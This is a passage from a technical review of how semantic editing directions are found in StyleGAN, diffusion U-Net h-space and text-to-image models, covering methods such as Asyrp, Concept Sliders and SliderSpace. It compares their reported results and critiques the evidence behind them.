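It is fair to make every method change the target attribute by the same amount, since a weak edit would otherwise look cleaner than a strong one. But three attributes are a narrow basis for a general ranking. Wu and colleagues chose them because all three methods could control them, which excludes attributes such as "young" that have no single channel. The classifiers may also confuse attributes that often appear together in their training photographs.

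### Reconstructing a photograph or editing it

These results all concern generated faces, whose codes are known. The ranking changes when codes are fitted to real photographs. When Wu and colleagues searched for codes by optimisation, S reproduced the photographs most accurately, followed by W+ and then W, but edits looked most natural in W, followed by W+ and then S.

S and W+ have more numbers to adjust, so the search can match more details of the photograph. But it can also produce combinations of values that the mapping network never produces and that the generator did not learn to handle in training. A direction that works well on ordinary codes may then distort the picture. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by training an encoder to predict the S code from the photograph, then refining that code with 50 steps of optimisation instead of several thousand. They believe that starting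 from the encoder's prediction keeps the code close to ordinary ones.

*Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation* (Tov, Alaluf and colleagues, 2021) studies the trade-off in W+. Its encoder, e4e, predicts one w vector for the whole picture and a small offset for each further layer. During training, the offsets all start at zero and are freed one after another, with a penalty on large ones. A discriminator also compares each layer's vector with real vectors from W, which pushes the encoder towards codes that the mapping network could have produced.

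Tov and colleagues compared this encoder with one trained without the two constraints. In the table below, LPIPS measures how different the reconstruction looks from the photograph, so lower is better. The last two columns show how often 87 people found the constrained encoder's picture more realistic.

| Subject | LPIPS, unconstrained | LPIPS, constrained | Constrained reconstruction preferred | Constrained edit preferred |
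|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.17 | 0.23 | 56.3% | 85.7% |
| Cars | 0.32 | 0.32 | 74.3% | 81.7% |
| Horses | 0.36 | 0.45 | 93.5% | 86.5% |

For faces, a moderate loss of accuracy made the edits much more convincing. However, people judged only realism, so a realistic picture could still win even if, because of the constraints, it no longer resembled the person in the photograph.

Automatic scores were inconclusive. For edited faces, the unconstrained encoder had a better FID (62.5 against 81.1), but the constrained one did better on SWD, another measure of realism (43.6 against 48.8). For cars, the unconstrained encoder did better on both measures, even though people preferred the constrained encoder's edits by more than four to one.

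More recent encoders have reduced the conflict by predicting a feature map for one of the generator's layers in addition to a W+ code. The feature map can record details that the code misses, such as a patterned hat. *MambaStyle* (Lopez, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2025) compares 13 methods on faces and reports an LPIPS of 0.199 for e4e, 0.019 for StyleFeatureEditor (2024) and 0.025 for MambaStyle. Both newer methods also beat e4e on all three edits tested. For removing a smile, the FID is 51.2 for e4e, 24.4 for StyleFeatureEditor and 27.1 for MambaStyle. The survey *Image Inversion* (2025) still lists balancing accuracy, editability and computing cost as a challenge.

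The editing scores need some care because they rely on the measure that didn't match people's judgments in the e4e experiment. Lopez and colleagues also describe comparing the edited faces with the same faces before editing, so an encoder that changed nothing would get a perfect score. They may have meant a comparison with faces that really have the attribute, since they collect such a set but don't mention using it.

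A better encoder also doesn't make a direction better at isolating one attribute. MambaStyle learns to edit from pairs of generated images, G(w) and G(w + d), where d is a direction from an earlier method such as InterFaceGAN. If d adds wrinkles along with grey hair, the training pairs will include the wrinkles, and the encoder will learn to add them.

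## Do diffusion models have a latent space with similar directions?

Diffusion models built on a U-Net have a latent space with similar directions, at least when they are trained on one kind of picture. In *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022) found that the same shift in h-space, the space of the U-Net's bottleneck activations, could make many faces smile without changing the model's weights. H-space is less convenient than W because a diffusion model runs its network many times for each picture, and the edit has to be repeated at many of those steps.

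### Why shifting the predicted noise has little effect

With the DDIM sampler, each denoising step has two parts:

x_{t−1} = √ᾱ_{t−1} · P_t + D_t

- P_t = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε) / √ᾱ_t
- D_t = √(1 − ᾱ_{t−1}) · ε

Here ε is the noise that the network predicts in x_t. P_t is the resulting estimate of the clean image. D_t adds back some of the predicted noise so that x_{t−1} has the right noise level for the next step.

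Suppose we try to edit the picture by adding a shift Δε to the predicted noise. P_t subtracts the noise and D_t adds it, so the two parts move in opposite directions. If β_t is the variance of the noise that training adds at step t, the net change in x_{t−1} is

(√(1 − ᾱ_{t−1}) − √(1 − ᾱ_t) / √(1 − β_t)) · Δε

Because β_t is small, the two terms in brackets are almost equal. In a common schedule of 1,000 steps, where β_t rises from 0.0001 to 0.02, the terms at step 500 are about 0.9595 and 0.9648, so only −0.0053Δε remains.

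Kwon and colleagues therefore shift only P_t and compute D_t from the original prediction. They call this the asymmetric reverse process, or Asyrp. At step 500, it changes x_{t−1} by −0.9648Δε, about 180 times as much as shifting both terms does.

They present the cancellation as a theorem, but their proof covers only a single step. Small changes in the same direction can add up over hundreds of steps, and each change is larger when the sampler takes fewer, longer steps. With 40 steps instead of 1,000, about 14% of the shift survives at the same point in the schedule. This may be why Haas and colleagues could edit pictures while shifting both parts. They found that Asyrp makes edits stronger but isn't necessary, and without it each step needs one network run instead of two.

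### Learning a shift from two phrases

Kwon and colleagues could learn a change to the predicted noise, Δε, that edited one picture, but the same Δε distorted others. They had more success shifting the U-Net's bottleneck activations h_t, which changes the predicted noise through the later layers. In the 256-pixel network they describe, the bottleneck is an 8 × 8 grid with 512 channels, so h_t has 32,768 numbers at each step.

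To learn a shift, they start with two phrases, such as "face" and "smiling face". CLIP, a network that maps images and texts into one shared space, turns the phrases into a target direction:

- ΔT = text("smiling face") − text("face")
- ΔI = image(edited P_t) − image(original P_t)
- loss = λ₁(1 − cos(ΔI, ΔT)) + λ₂|edited P_t − original P_t|

The λ₁ term is small when the picture changes in the same way as the description. The λ₂ term penalises every change to the picture, which discourages unnecessary ones. Since P_t is an estimate of the clean picture, the loss can guide training at each step, before the picture is finished.

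A small network f_t takes h_t and the step number and outputs the shift Δh_t. Training it on 1,000 images takes about 20 minutes on three graphics cards, while the diffusion model stays fixed. Editing a photograph then takes four stages:

1. Run DDIM in reverse to find the starting noise that reproduces the photograph.
2. From step 1,000 down to a step t_edit, add Δh_t to the bottleneck when computing P_t, but not when computing D_t.
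3. Continue with ordinary denoising.
4. Near the end (below step 167 for faces), add a little fresh noise at each step, which improves fine detail.

The edit comes early because a diffusion model generates the overall content of a picture before its details. Kwon and colleagues set t_edit, the step where the edit stops, at the point where P_t already looks much like the original photograph, and extend the interval for changes that are larger as measured by CLIP. For faces, the smile edit stops at step 513, a Pixar style at 446 and a Frida Kahlo self-portrait at 321. The edit is weak if it stops too early and changes more than necessary if it stops too late.

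### Does the same shift work on every picture and at every step?

Kwon and colleagues tried Asyrp on models trained on faces, dogs, churches, bedrooms and painted portraits. They claim that h-space has several of the properties that make GAN directions useful, and support each claim with example pictures.

A shift that they optimised to make one face smile also made other faces smile. This matters because f_t computes a new shift for every picture, so most of their edits are not fixed directions in the sense of G(w + αn). They also averaged the shifts from 20 pictures, and this fixed average gave almost the same results as f_t.

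Multiplying the shift by a larger number strengthened the smile. Negative multiples reduced it, although f_t was not trained on them. Adding the shifts for "young", "sad" and "Neanderthal" combined their effects. Random shifts of the same size as the smile shift left the picture realistic, whereas random shifts in the predicted noise severely distorted it.

The shift was also roughly consistent across denoising steps. When Kwon and colleagues averaged it over all the edited steps and added the average at each one, the results were similar apart from slight differences in details such as hair. The individual shifts differed more from this average as denoising went on, and the consistency was weaker for styles and subjects absent from the training data.

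Eighty people compared Asyrp's edits with those of DiffusionCLIP, which fine-tunes the whole model for each edit. They preferred Asyrp's edits 95% of the time for smiling and sad faces, 63% for Pixar and Neanderthal faces, and 77% for churches. These results reflect how good the edits look, and don't show whether the edits change other attributes.

A segmentation test bears more directly on side effects. After Asyrp's smile edit, the face regions matched those in the original with a score of 89.0%, compared with 91.4% for DiffusionCLIP. For the Pixar style, the scores were 76.5% and 89.9%. Kwon and colleagues attribute Asyrp's lower scores to structural changes that the edits require. That is plausible, since a smile has to move the mouth, but the score doesn't distinguish necessary changes from unwanted ones.

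A public reproduction, *asyrp extension*, obtained similar edits and confirmed that the smile grows with the size of the shift. Its CLIP scores for five attributes differed from the reported ones, with three higher and two lower.

### Why the bottleneck?

Kwon and colleagues also trained f_t on other layers of the U-Net. Shifts in the first six layers barely changed the image. Shifts in the layers just before and after the bottleneck worked but were difficult to tune, and shifts in later layers produced severe visual errors. The bottleneck has the smallest grid, and no skip connection feeds into it directly.

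Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Backbone Refinement for Diffusion Models via Internal-Latent Analysis*, offer a partial explanation based on noise. If a convolution has weights λ_i and its inputs carry independent noise of equal strength, the noise in its output is √(Σλ_i²) times as strong. They report average factors of 0.2036 and 0.1509 for the two downsampling layers in SDXL, and conclude that downsampling suppresses noise on the way to the bottleneck.

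A small factor doesn't guarantee a cleaner signal, though. A kernel that averages nine neighbouring values, each with a weight of 1/9, cuts the noise to a third and leaves an evenly coloured area unchanged. A kernel with a single weight of 0.2 cuts the noise to a fifth, but it weakens the picture by the same factor, so the picture is no clearer. The calculation also covers only one linear layer, while a U-Net has normalisation and nonlinear functions between its layers. Even if the bottleneck is less noisy, that alone wouldn't explain why directions in it change age or expression.

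### Finding directions without a text description

Haas and colleagues applied PCA to h-space, much as *GANSpace* applied it to W. They generated random faces with a diffusion model trained on CelebA, saved the bottleneck activations at every step, and computed the principal components separately for each step. Their jth direction combines the jth component from all the steps. Components with the same rank need not mean the same thing at different steps, but several of the combined directions clearly changed pose, gender, age or smiling. Random directions of the same length barely changed the face, and longer ones quickly degraded it.

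Most of these directions changed the whole face. The smile was the only localised change that Haas and colleagues saw, and none of the components closed the eyes. To find more local edits, they looked at one picture at a time. Let J_t be the matrix of derivatives of the predicted noise with respect to h_t. A small step v in h-space changes the prediction by about J_t v, so they look for the v of length one that maximises

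‖J_t v‖² = vᵀJ_tᵀJ_t v

This is SeFa's calculation with J_t in place of the weight matrix A. Because the rest of the U-Net is not linear, J_t differs from picture to picture and from step to step. For a 256×256 colour image and 32,768 bottleneck numbers, it would also have about 6.4 billion entries.

Haas and colleagues use power iteration to avoid storing the matrix. They start with random vectors, multiply them repeatedly by J_tᵀJ_t, and keep them perpendicular to one another. Each multiplication stretches a vector most along the directions with the largest effect, so the vectors gradually turn towards those directions. Automatic differentiation can compute the products without building the matrix.

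The resulting directions opened and closed the eyes or mouth and raised the eyebrows. Each came from a single face but had a similar effect on others. Haas and colleagues can also restrict the calculation to one region of the image. They also used labels from a classifier to find directions for age, gender, glasses and smiling, and applied a projection when a direction changed several attributes at once.

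Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, edit the noisy image x_t instead. They measure a small step v in x_t by how far it moves the bottleneck activations in h-space, ‖Jv‖, where J now contains the derivatives of those activations with respect to x_t. In Riemannian geometry, which studies distances on curved spaces, this is called a pullback metric. The steps that move the activations farthest, among all steps of the same ordinary length, form a local basis for editing that noisy image.

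A local direction found for one image may not work on another. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) write in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* that averaging local directions over many images fails to give a shared direction for many interesting attributes. Strong edits also require recomputing the direction along the way, which takes a lot of computation. Zhang and colleagues were proposing a rival method, so they had a reason to stress these limits.

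Their own method generates pairs of pictures from the same starting noise, applies a randomly chosen shift k in h-space to one of them, and gives each pair to Voynov and Babenko's reconstructor. As in Asyrp, a small network computes the shift from h_t, so the shift can vary between pictures even though a given k is supposed to have the same meaning everywhere.

In a first attempt on handwritten digits, the learned shifts turned every digit into the same meaningless pattern, a shortcut that Voynov and Babenko had also had to block. Limiting the length of each direction was not a solution here, because nobody knows the normal range of codes in h-space. Penalizing changed pixels did not help enough. Zhang and colleagues solved the problem with a discriminator trained to distinguish the shifted pictures from the unshifted ones, as in a GAN.

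Directions can also come from the model's weights alone. Anand, Vali and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Attention Decomposition for Training Free Diffusion Editing*, extend SeFa to the self-attention layers of a U-Net, in which each location draws on information from the others. Such a layer multiplies its input by three weight matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V. Anand and colleagues take the leading eigenvectors of

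C = W_QᵀW_Q + W_KᵀW_K + W_VᵀW_V

and add them to the layer's input between 80% and 50% of the maximum noise step. In a face model, the leading directions changed age and gender, and later ones changed smaller parts of the face. In models trained on cats, cars and rooms, the leading directions mainly changed pose and shape.

They tested 15 directions on 100 faces. The average similarity between the original and edited person, measured with a face recognition network, was 0.82 for the new method, 0.75 for Asyrp and 0.78 for the method of Park and colleagues. The directional CLIP score was 0.75 for the new method and 0.62 for Asyrp. Kwon and colleagues had reported 0.92 for Asyrp's smile edit. The two tests used different attributes and settings, but the gap between Asyrp's scores suggests that a baseline's score depends heavily on its setup.

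The mathematical argument is less convincing than the images and does not fully explain why the edits would work. It assumes that the features entering the layer are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which Anand and colleagues expect to be roughly true while the noise is strong. Their derivation also arrives at W_V W_Vᵀ but then uses W_VᵀW_V in the formula for C, and the two matrices generally have different eigenvectors.

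### Moving StyleGAN's controls into h-space

None of these methods gives h-space a ready-made set of separate controls like the style channels in S. Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *GeoNaviDiff*, borrow the channels themselves. They select style channels with the method from *Fantastic Style Channels and Where to Find Them*, and use a vision-language model to discard the meaningless ones. They then train a network to translate a change in a style channel into a change in h-space:

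1. Convert a photograph N into a StyleGAN2 code with the e4e encoder. Generate a reconstruction R and an edited version V that differs from R in one style channel.
2. Add the same noise to N, R and V, and record the bottleneck activations of each. Scale these to length one, which places them on a sphere.
3. Find the shortest arc on the sphere from R to V. Its direction and length represent the edit.
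4. Carry this direction along the sphere to N without changing its length, an operation called parallel transport.
5. Train a single network, the Navigator, to predict the result from the style change, the denoising step and the activations of N.

Sun and colleagues use the reconstruction R because e4e misses details of the photograph. If they compared N directly with V, the difference would include a lost hat pattern as well as the new smile, and even an edit of size zero would produce a shift.

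At editing time, the Navigator's output gives an angle θ and a unit direction e, perpendicular to the current normalised activations p. The edited activations are

r(cos θ · p + sin θ · e)

where r is the original length. This moves along the sphere, while Asyrp's addition moves in a straight line and usually changes the length. For example, adding a perpendicular shift of length 5 to an activation vector of length 10 gives a vector of length 11.2.

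Sun and colleagues' concern about length comes from *Training-free Content Injection using h-space in Diffusion Models* (Jeong, Kwon and Uh, 2024), which describes a way to put the content of one image into another by combining their bottleneck features. According to Sun and colleagues, it showed that the length of the bottleneck activations correlates with that of the skip connections, and that breaking this relationship causes visible errors.

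They report the following scores for FID and for OFlow, which measures how much an edit spreads beyond its intended area. Lower is better for both.

| Method | Faces: FID / OFlow | Animal faces: FID / OFlow | Cars: FID / OFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| e4e | 75.74 / 0.30 | 26.65 / 0.23 | 84.08 / 0.34 |
| Asyrp | 53.91 / 0.18 | 20.90 / 0.15 | 28.52 / 0.19 |
| GeoNaviDiff | 26.78 / 0.08 | 13.66 / 0.07 | 18.92 / 0.06 |

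GeoNaviDiff also scored between 0.69 and 0.76 for DCI disentanglement on these datasets. Sun and colleagues give no DCI score for Asyrp, because it has no fixed latent codes to test. All the figures come from their own runs.

The method also has StyleGAN's limits. It picks up any side effects of the style channels it learns from, and it needs a StyleGAN trained on the same kind of picture. If an attribute has no channel of its own, as with "young" in the search by Wu and colleagues, there is no obvious single control to transfer.

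### Beyond small models of faces

Most of this evidence comes from models that work directly on small pictures of a single subject, usually aligned faces. *CASL* (2026) still runs Asyrp as a baseline on a 256-pixel model of celebrity faces. Aligned faces make it easier for a fixed shift to work, because the mouth is always in nearly the same cell of the 8 × 8 grid. Directions have also been found in models of churches, bedrooms, animals and cars, but each of these models covers a narrow range of pictures too.

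Asyrp could also edit pictures from a model trained on ImageNet, which covers a thousand categories, but the model's activations did not group neatly by category. A single orange, many oranges, a cut orange and one segment all had different activations, so Kwon and colleagues had to collect similar pictures before they could learn a direction. They also found that Asyrp rarely changed the overall style or the objects around the main subject, and they left Stable Diffusion to future research.

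Later work has found meaningful information in the bottleneck of these larger models. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) uses h-space in a latent diffusion model to guide artistic style, and reports that the activations for different artists formed separate clusters at all four noise levels tested.

*SCALEX* (Zeng, Chen and Wong, 2025) reads directions from Stable Diffusion 1.5 by giving it a prompt and recording the bottleneck activations. When recorded during ordinary generation, these activations were noisy and depended strongly on the denoising step. *Diffusion Mental Averages* (2026) also describes the model's semantic space as changing from step to step. These results are compatible with what Kwon and colleagues found, because a learned shift can have a similar effect at many steps even if the activations it is added to differ greatly between those steps.

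To get around the problem, Zeng and colleagues add a LoRA that trains the model to jump to a finished picture in one step, and they record only that step. They then compare a neutral prompt such as "a doctor" with male and female versions:

Δ = d(female, neutral) − d(male, neutral)

Here d is the cosine distance between two activation vectors. If the neutral prompt is 0.30 from the female version and 0.20 from the male version, Δ is 0.10, and the neutral prompt is closer to the male version. "Chef", "construction worker" and "police officer" were consistently closer to male, while "teacher" was more balanced. Replacing "male" and "female" with "man" and "woman" gave very similar results across professions (a correlation of 0.92), but titles such as "Mr." and "Ms." gave less similar results (0.72).

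Zeng and colleagues generated pictures from the neutral prompts and classified them with CLIP. The professions closest to male produced the fewest women. This supports Δ as a measure of the model's bias, but the vectors may also contain age, clothing or background that usually goes with the profession and gender. In an intervention test, the researchers added averaged vectors for concepts such as "curly hair" and "square plates" to the bottleneck during new generations, and the concepts appeared in their example pictures.

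## How are directions found in text-to-image models?

Researchers find most directions in text-to-image models by contrasting two prompts, such as "old person" and "young person", or by analysing how the images generated from a single prompt differ. They then build each direction into the model's weights, add it to the text embedding, or apply it to the activations.

Editing the prompt is simpler but gives only coarse control. Even with the same starting noise, changing "person" to "old person" may also change the pose, the background or the person's identity. Small changes, such as making someone slightly older, are also hard to specify in words.

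### Concept Sliders: storing a contrast between prompts in a LoRA

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*, trained a separate LoRA for each attribute, mostly in SDXL. In a layer with weights W₀, the slider changes the weights to

W = W₀ + αBA

where B and A are narrow matrices and α sets the strength of the edit. If W₀ has 1,280 rows and 1,280 columns, a full change to it has about 1.6 million numbers. A change of rank 4 has only 10,240.

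To train a slider for age, one chooses a prompt to modify, c ("person"), and two opposed prompts, c₊ ("old person") and c₋ ("young person"). The new model should generate a picture X with probability

P*(X | c) ∝ P(X | c) · (P(c₊ | X) / P(c₋ | X))^η

With η = 1, a picture that is four times as likely to match "old" as "young" becomes four times as probable, relative to a picture that matches both equally. A diffusion model doesn't compute these probabilities, but at each noise level its noise prediction is proportional to the gradient of the log probability. After applying Bayes' rule and taking gradients, the goal becomes a target for the noise prediction:

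ε_target = ε(x_t, c) + η[ε(x_t, c₊) − ε(x_t, c₋)]

The frozen model computes all three predictions on the right, so this version needs no photographs. Training adjusts B and A until the model with the slider predicts ε_target from the plain prompt c.

A single pair of prompts can give an entangled direction. If the model's old people are more often white than its young people, the difference between the two predictions will include race. Gandikota and colleagues therefore add a list of attributes p to preserve, and sum the contrast over the list:

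ε_target = ε(x_t, c) + η Σ_p [ε(x_t, (c₊, p)) − ε(x_t, (c₋, p))]

If both prompts include the same race, as in "old Asian person" and "young Asian person", race should mostly cancel out of the contrast between them. Like White's balanced samples for GANs, this only protects attributes that someone has thought of.

When generating a picture, Gandikota and colleagues leave the slider off for the first denoising steps, which determine the layout, and then switch it on. Switching it on earlier makes the edit stronger but changes more of the picture.

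The age slider was tested on 2,500 images. In the table below, the change in CLIP score measures how much better the image matches the description after the edit. LPIPS measures the visual difference from the original, and interference is the share of people whose apparent race or gender changed.

| Method | Change in CLIP score | LPIPS | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-to-Prompt | 1.10 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
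| Adding a second prompt during generation | 3.14 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Concept Slider | 3.93 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Slider without the preservation terms | 3.39 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| Slider without the low-rank limit | 3.18 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

Without the preservation terms, interference was as high as for the two methods that need no training, so the terms clearly matter. But the test covered only race and gender, the kind of attribute the terms are meant to protect, so it doesn't show whether the slider also changed clothing or expression. Prompt-to-Prompt is an earlier method that changes the prompt but reuses attention patterns from the original picture. The slider's advantage over it varied by attribute. For making cars rusty, the two methods had almost the same effect on the CLIP score, but the slider had a much lower LPIPS (0.09 against 0.25). For changing the sky, the LPIPS scores were close (0.13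 and 0.15).

### Sliders from before-and-after pictures

Some changes are hard to put into words, such as a particular eyebrow shape. For these, Gandikota and colleagues use pairs of pictures, with A before the change and B after it. They add the same kind of noise as in ordinary training and minimise

‖ε₋(x_t^A) − ε‖² + ‖ε₊(x_t^B) − ε‖²

Here ε₊ and ε₋ are the predictions with the LoRA multiplied by +1 and −1, respectively. To a first approximation, if the LoRA shifts one prediction by δ, it shifts the other by −δ. The LoRA therefore can't easily learn features that A and B share, because these would need the same shift in both.

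A slider trained on pairs with small and large eyes increased the area of the eyes by 175%, close to the 184% in the training pairs, with an LPIPS of 0.06. Custom Diffusion and Textual Inversion, which teach a model new concepts from unpaired images, increased it by 97% and 81%, with an LPIPS above 0.2. They also picked up blond hair or blue eyes from the training images. Neither method was designed for this kind of edit, so the comparison mainly shows the value of training on pairs.

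The same procedure can transfer StyleGAN's controls to a diffusion model. Gandikota and colleagues used the search method from *StyleSpace Analysis* to find style channels in a StyleGAN3 trained on faces. One controlled the cheekbones, another the width of the left side of the face, and a third the distance between the eyes. For each channel, they generated pairs of faces with the channel turned down and up, and trained a slider on the pairs. The sliders made similar changes to faces from Stable Diffusion, but the evidence is a set of example pictures.

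### SliderSpace: finding sliders from one prompt

Concept Sliders require someone to name or illustrate the attribute first. Gandikota, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SliderSpace*, look instead for the main ways in which pictures from one prompt differ, much as GANSpace did for random codes:

1. Generate about 5,000 pictures from a prompt such as "picture of a monster", and save the model's estimate of the finished picture at each denoising step.
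2. Convert the estimates into CLIP features and compute the principal components v₁, v₂, and so on.
3. Train one LoRA per component, so that switching on slider i changes the picture's CLIP features in the direction v_i.

The loss for slider i is 1 − cos(Δφ_i, v_i), where Δφ_i is the change in CLIP features that the slider causes. The method finds 64 directions in under two hours on one graphics card. Most tests used SDXL-DMD, a version of SDXL that needs only four denoising steps and tends to produce similar pictures for the same prompt. The method also works on FLUX Schnell, a diffusion transformer.

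To measure diversity, Gandikota and colleagues generated 2,500 pictures per concept, switching on three of 32 sliders at random for each picture. These pictures differed more from one another, as measured by DreamSim, than the model's usual output, and they matched the prompt about as well. In another test, sliders trained on a broad range of prompts lowered the FID of SDXL-DMD from 15.52 to 12.12, close to the original SDXL's 11.72.

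People also compared pairs of image grids, one made with SliderSpace and one without. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that SliderSpace won.

| Compared with | More diverse | More useful | More creative |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-DMD | 72.4 | 66.0 | 68.1 |
| SDXL-DMD with prompts expanded by a language model | 62.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| SDXL | 65.3 | 61.2 | 59.2 |

For artistic styles, the comparison included pictures prompted with the names of real artists, from a list of 4,388 that volunteers compiled by hand. People found SliderSpace's pictures about as diverse as these, picking them as more diverse in 54% of comparisons, and picked them as more useful in 63%.

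These results show that the sliders together produce variety. They are weaker evidence on whether a single slider changes one nameable thing, because people judged grids of pictures made with random combinations of three sliders. A language model named the individual sliders, and Gandikota and colleagues note that its labels are not always accurate. The principal components are perpendicular in CLIP's feature space, but perpendicular components can still mix attributes, as GANSpace showed.

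The choice of CLIP also affects which directions the method finds. When the researchers applied PCA to the estimated pictures themselves, the sliders controlled colour, texture and shape instead of meaning. When they used features from a face recognition network, they found directions for age and facial appearance. They acknowledge that CLIP may miss some culturally specific or subtle artistic concepts.

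### ELROND: directions in the embedding of one word

Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026), in *ELROND*, avoid CLIP's image features by using the diffusion model's own gradients. They change only the embedding e of one word in the prompt, such as "cat", to e + λd, and leave the weights alone. To find d, they generate 10,000 pictures from one prompt and repeat the following for 10,000 pairs. They add strong noise to the first picture, let the model estimate the clean version, and measure the squared distance between this estimate f and the second picture z. The gradient of that distance with respect to e is

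g = 2Jᵀ(f − z)

where J contains the derivatives of f with respect to e. Multiplying by Jᵀ removes any difference between the pictures that the word's embedding cannot affect. PCA on the gradients then gives the directions. A sparse autoencoder can replace PCA here (the next section covers its use on a diffusion model's activations).

If J were the same for every pair, and the pictures differed equally in all directions, this PCA would find the eigenvectors of JᵀJ. Haas and colleagues computed the same kind of eigenvectors in h-space. ELROND differs by giving more weight to the ways the model's pictures actually vary.

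Skierś and colleagues tested the method on a small model that draws coloured shapes from a known set of controls. For squares and triangles, the recovered directions covered about 95% of the true ones. For circles, the method found eight dimensions instead of six. The two extra directions changed the picture six to nine times as much as random ones, so the model did respond to them, even though they had no meaning in the training data.

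For five words in SDXL, PCA found between 65 and 95 significant directions in a space of 2,048 dimensions. Moving along these directions changed pictures about three times as much as random steps of the same length (DreamSim distances of 0.22 to 0.29, compared with 0.07 to 0.10). This comparison shows that the model is sensitive to particular directions, not just to any change in the embedding, but it doesn't show that a person could name those directions. Some had almost no visible effect, and others added chaotic textures.

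In a prompt with two subjects, strongly changing the embedding of one subject's word sometimes altered the other subject as well. Skierś and colleagues attribute this to the text encoder, which computes each word's embedding partly from the surrounding words. ELROND also found directions in FLUX Schnell for car styles, dog breeds and poses, but supports this only with example pictures.

ELROND reportedly produces more diverse pictures than SliderSpace. With equal computing time, it did so for four of the five words tested, but for all five words, the more diverse method matched the prompt less well. Part of ELROND's advantage may therefore come from stronger edits.

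Their criticism of CLIP's axes is also less conclusive than it looks, because their measurement may mostly reflect random variation from one picture to the next. They moved between the embeddings of two prompts in equal steps and tracked the resulting pictures in CLIP's feature space. The average cosine between consecutive steps was −0.47, which they take as a sign of a strongly curved path. But small steps along a smooth curve would have a positive cosine. Points scattered at random around a fixed centre give −0.5, because each step tends to undo the one before it.

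### Token directions in an autoregressive model

Directions in the text embedding also work outside diffusion models. In *Attribute Token Arithmetic*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) use Infinity, an autoregressive model that generates a picture as a series of tokens, from a coarse grid to finer ones. They subtract the embedding of "A" in "A cat" from the average embedding of "A fat" in "A fat cat", then add a multiple of the difference to the embedding of "A", which makes the cat fatter. Adding the direction to "ground" doesn't make the cat fatter, and optimising the direction on "cat" changes which cat appears.

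Yang and colleagues also learn a cleaner direction from one reference picture, such as one of a fat cat. With the model frozen, they train one vector that makes the prompt "a cat" reproduce the picture and another that does the same for "a fat cat". The first vector has to supply both the fatness and the individual cat, but the second only has to supply the individual cat because its prompt already includes "fat". Subtracting the second from the first should leave fatness, and they show that the resulting direction can also make a chair fat.

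For a fair comparison with Concept Sliders, they trained a slider on the same model. Their method scored higher for making the intended change (0.567 against 0.532) and for preserving the rest of the picture (0.895 against 0.879). When they reworded the prompts slightly, their method's scores fell to 0.541 and 0.864, so its advantage over the slider is about the same size as the effect of rewording.

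### Very large channels in diffusion transformers

The third place to look is the activations. *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture* (Turri, Bucciarelli and colleagues, 2026) studies diffusion transformer channels whose average activation is much larger than the rest. It tests five models, including three versions of FLUX.

Setting the largest channels to zero severely damaged the pictures, while zeroing the same number of the smallest had little effect. This alone is weak evidence that the largest channels carry meaning, because zeroing a channel already near zero hardly changes anything. Where the channels are active in the image is more informative. In one FLUX model, Turri and colleagues grouped the image tokens into two clusters using only the 12 largest channels of a layer. In the best layer, the clusters matched the picture's foreground and background with an intersection over union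 of about 0.5, compared with about 0.2 for the smallest channels. Random channels fell in between.

They then generated two pictures from the same noise but different prompts, and copied the largest channels from the first into the second:

new activations = (1 − m) · x_second + m · x_first

The mask m is 1 for the chosen channels and 0 elsewhere. Because the noise is the same, the differences between the two sets of activations come from the prompts. When Turri and colleagues copied the channels at every location in the middle layers of FLUX.1-schnell, the second picture became almost identical to the first. When they copied them only at the locations of the first picture's main subject, the result combined the two pictures.

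The large channels therefore carry much of what the prompt determines, but calling them "few" is misleading because the best transfers copied 1,024 channels, or 512 in one model, not just the 12 that separate foreground from background. The main results also compare the swap with blending the two generations, not with copying the same number of ordinary channels. In FLUX.1-schnell, the swap scored 20.1 for combined similarity to both pictures, and blending the compressed pictures at each step scored 18.5. In FLUX.1-dev, the scores were 19.2 and 4.4.

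Turri and colleagues also cite an earlier paper, *Massive Activations are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers*, in which disturbing these channels damaged fine detail but left the overall content largely unchanged. The two findings may be compatible if the effect depends on how many channels are changed and in which layers.

Copying channels also doesn't give a reusable direction, because the vector added to the second picture, m · (x_first − x_second), changes with the pair of pictures, the location and the denoising step.

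### Does a slider reveal a direction or add one?

Training a slider on opposed prompts probably exposes something the model could already do, rather than teaching it something new. The training target consists entirely of the frozen model's own predictions, and no new images are used.

Ezra, Zisling and colleagues (2025) eliminated the training in *FreeSliders*. Their method runs the frozen model with only the plain prompt for the first few steps. At each later step, it runs the model with the plain, positive and negative prompts and combines the three predictions using the Concept Sliders formula. They compared it with other methods on ten attributes in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The range metric measures how much the picture's match with the two opposed prompts changes from one end of the slider to the other.

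| Method | Training for each attribute? | Range (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Sliders | yes | 2.54 | 0.062 |
| Prompt Sliders, which learn a new text embedding | yes | 0.08 | 0.065 |
| Prompt-to-Prompt | no | 0.57 | 0.125 |
| Adding the difference between two text embeddings | no | 0.93 | 0.019 |
| FreeSliders | no | 2.85 | 0.018 |

FreeSliders matched or exceeded the trained sliders, so training was not necessary for these edits. Generating a picture took 9.5 seconds instead of 6.5, but a Concept Slider first needed 22 minutes of training. The difference in range between the two is small compared with the reported spread of about 0.8 for each. Ezra and colleagues also left out the preservation terms, so their test doesn't show which method better avoids changing race along with age. (They found that equal steps in strength don't produce equal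 changes in the picture, a problem for a later section.)

Gandikota and colleagues also trained a slider for hands, using only phrases such as "realistic hands, five fingers" and "poorly drawn hands". Raters found distorted hands in 62% of ordinary SDXL pictures and in 22% of those made with the slider. The slider's training included no pictures of hands, so the information about what hands should look like must have come from the model itself.

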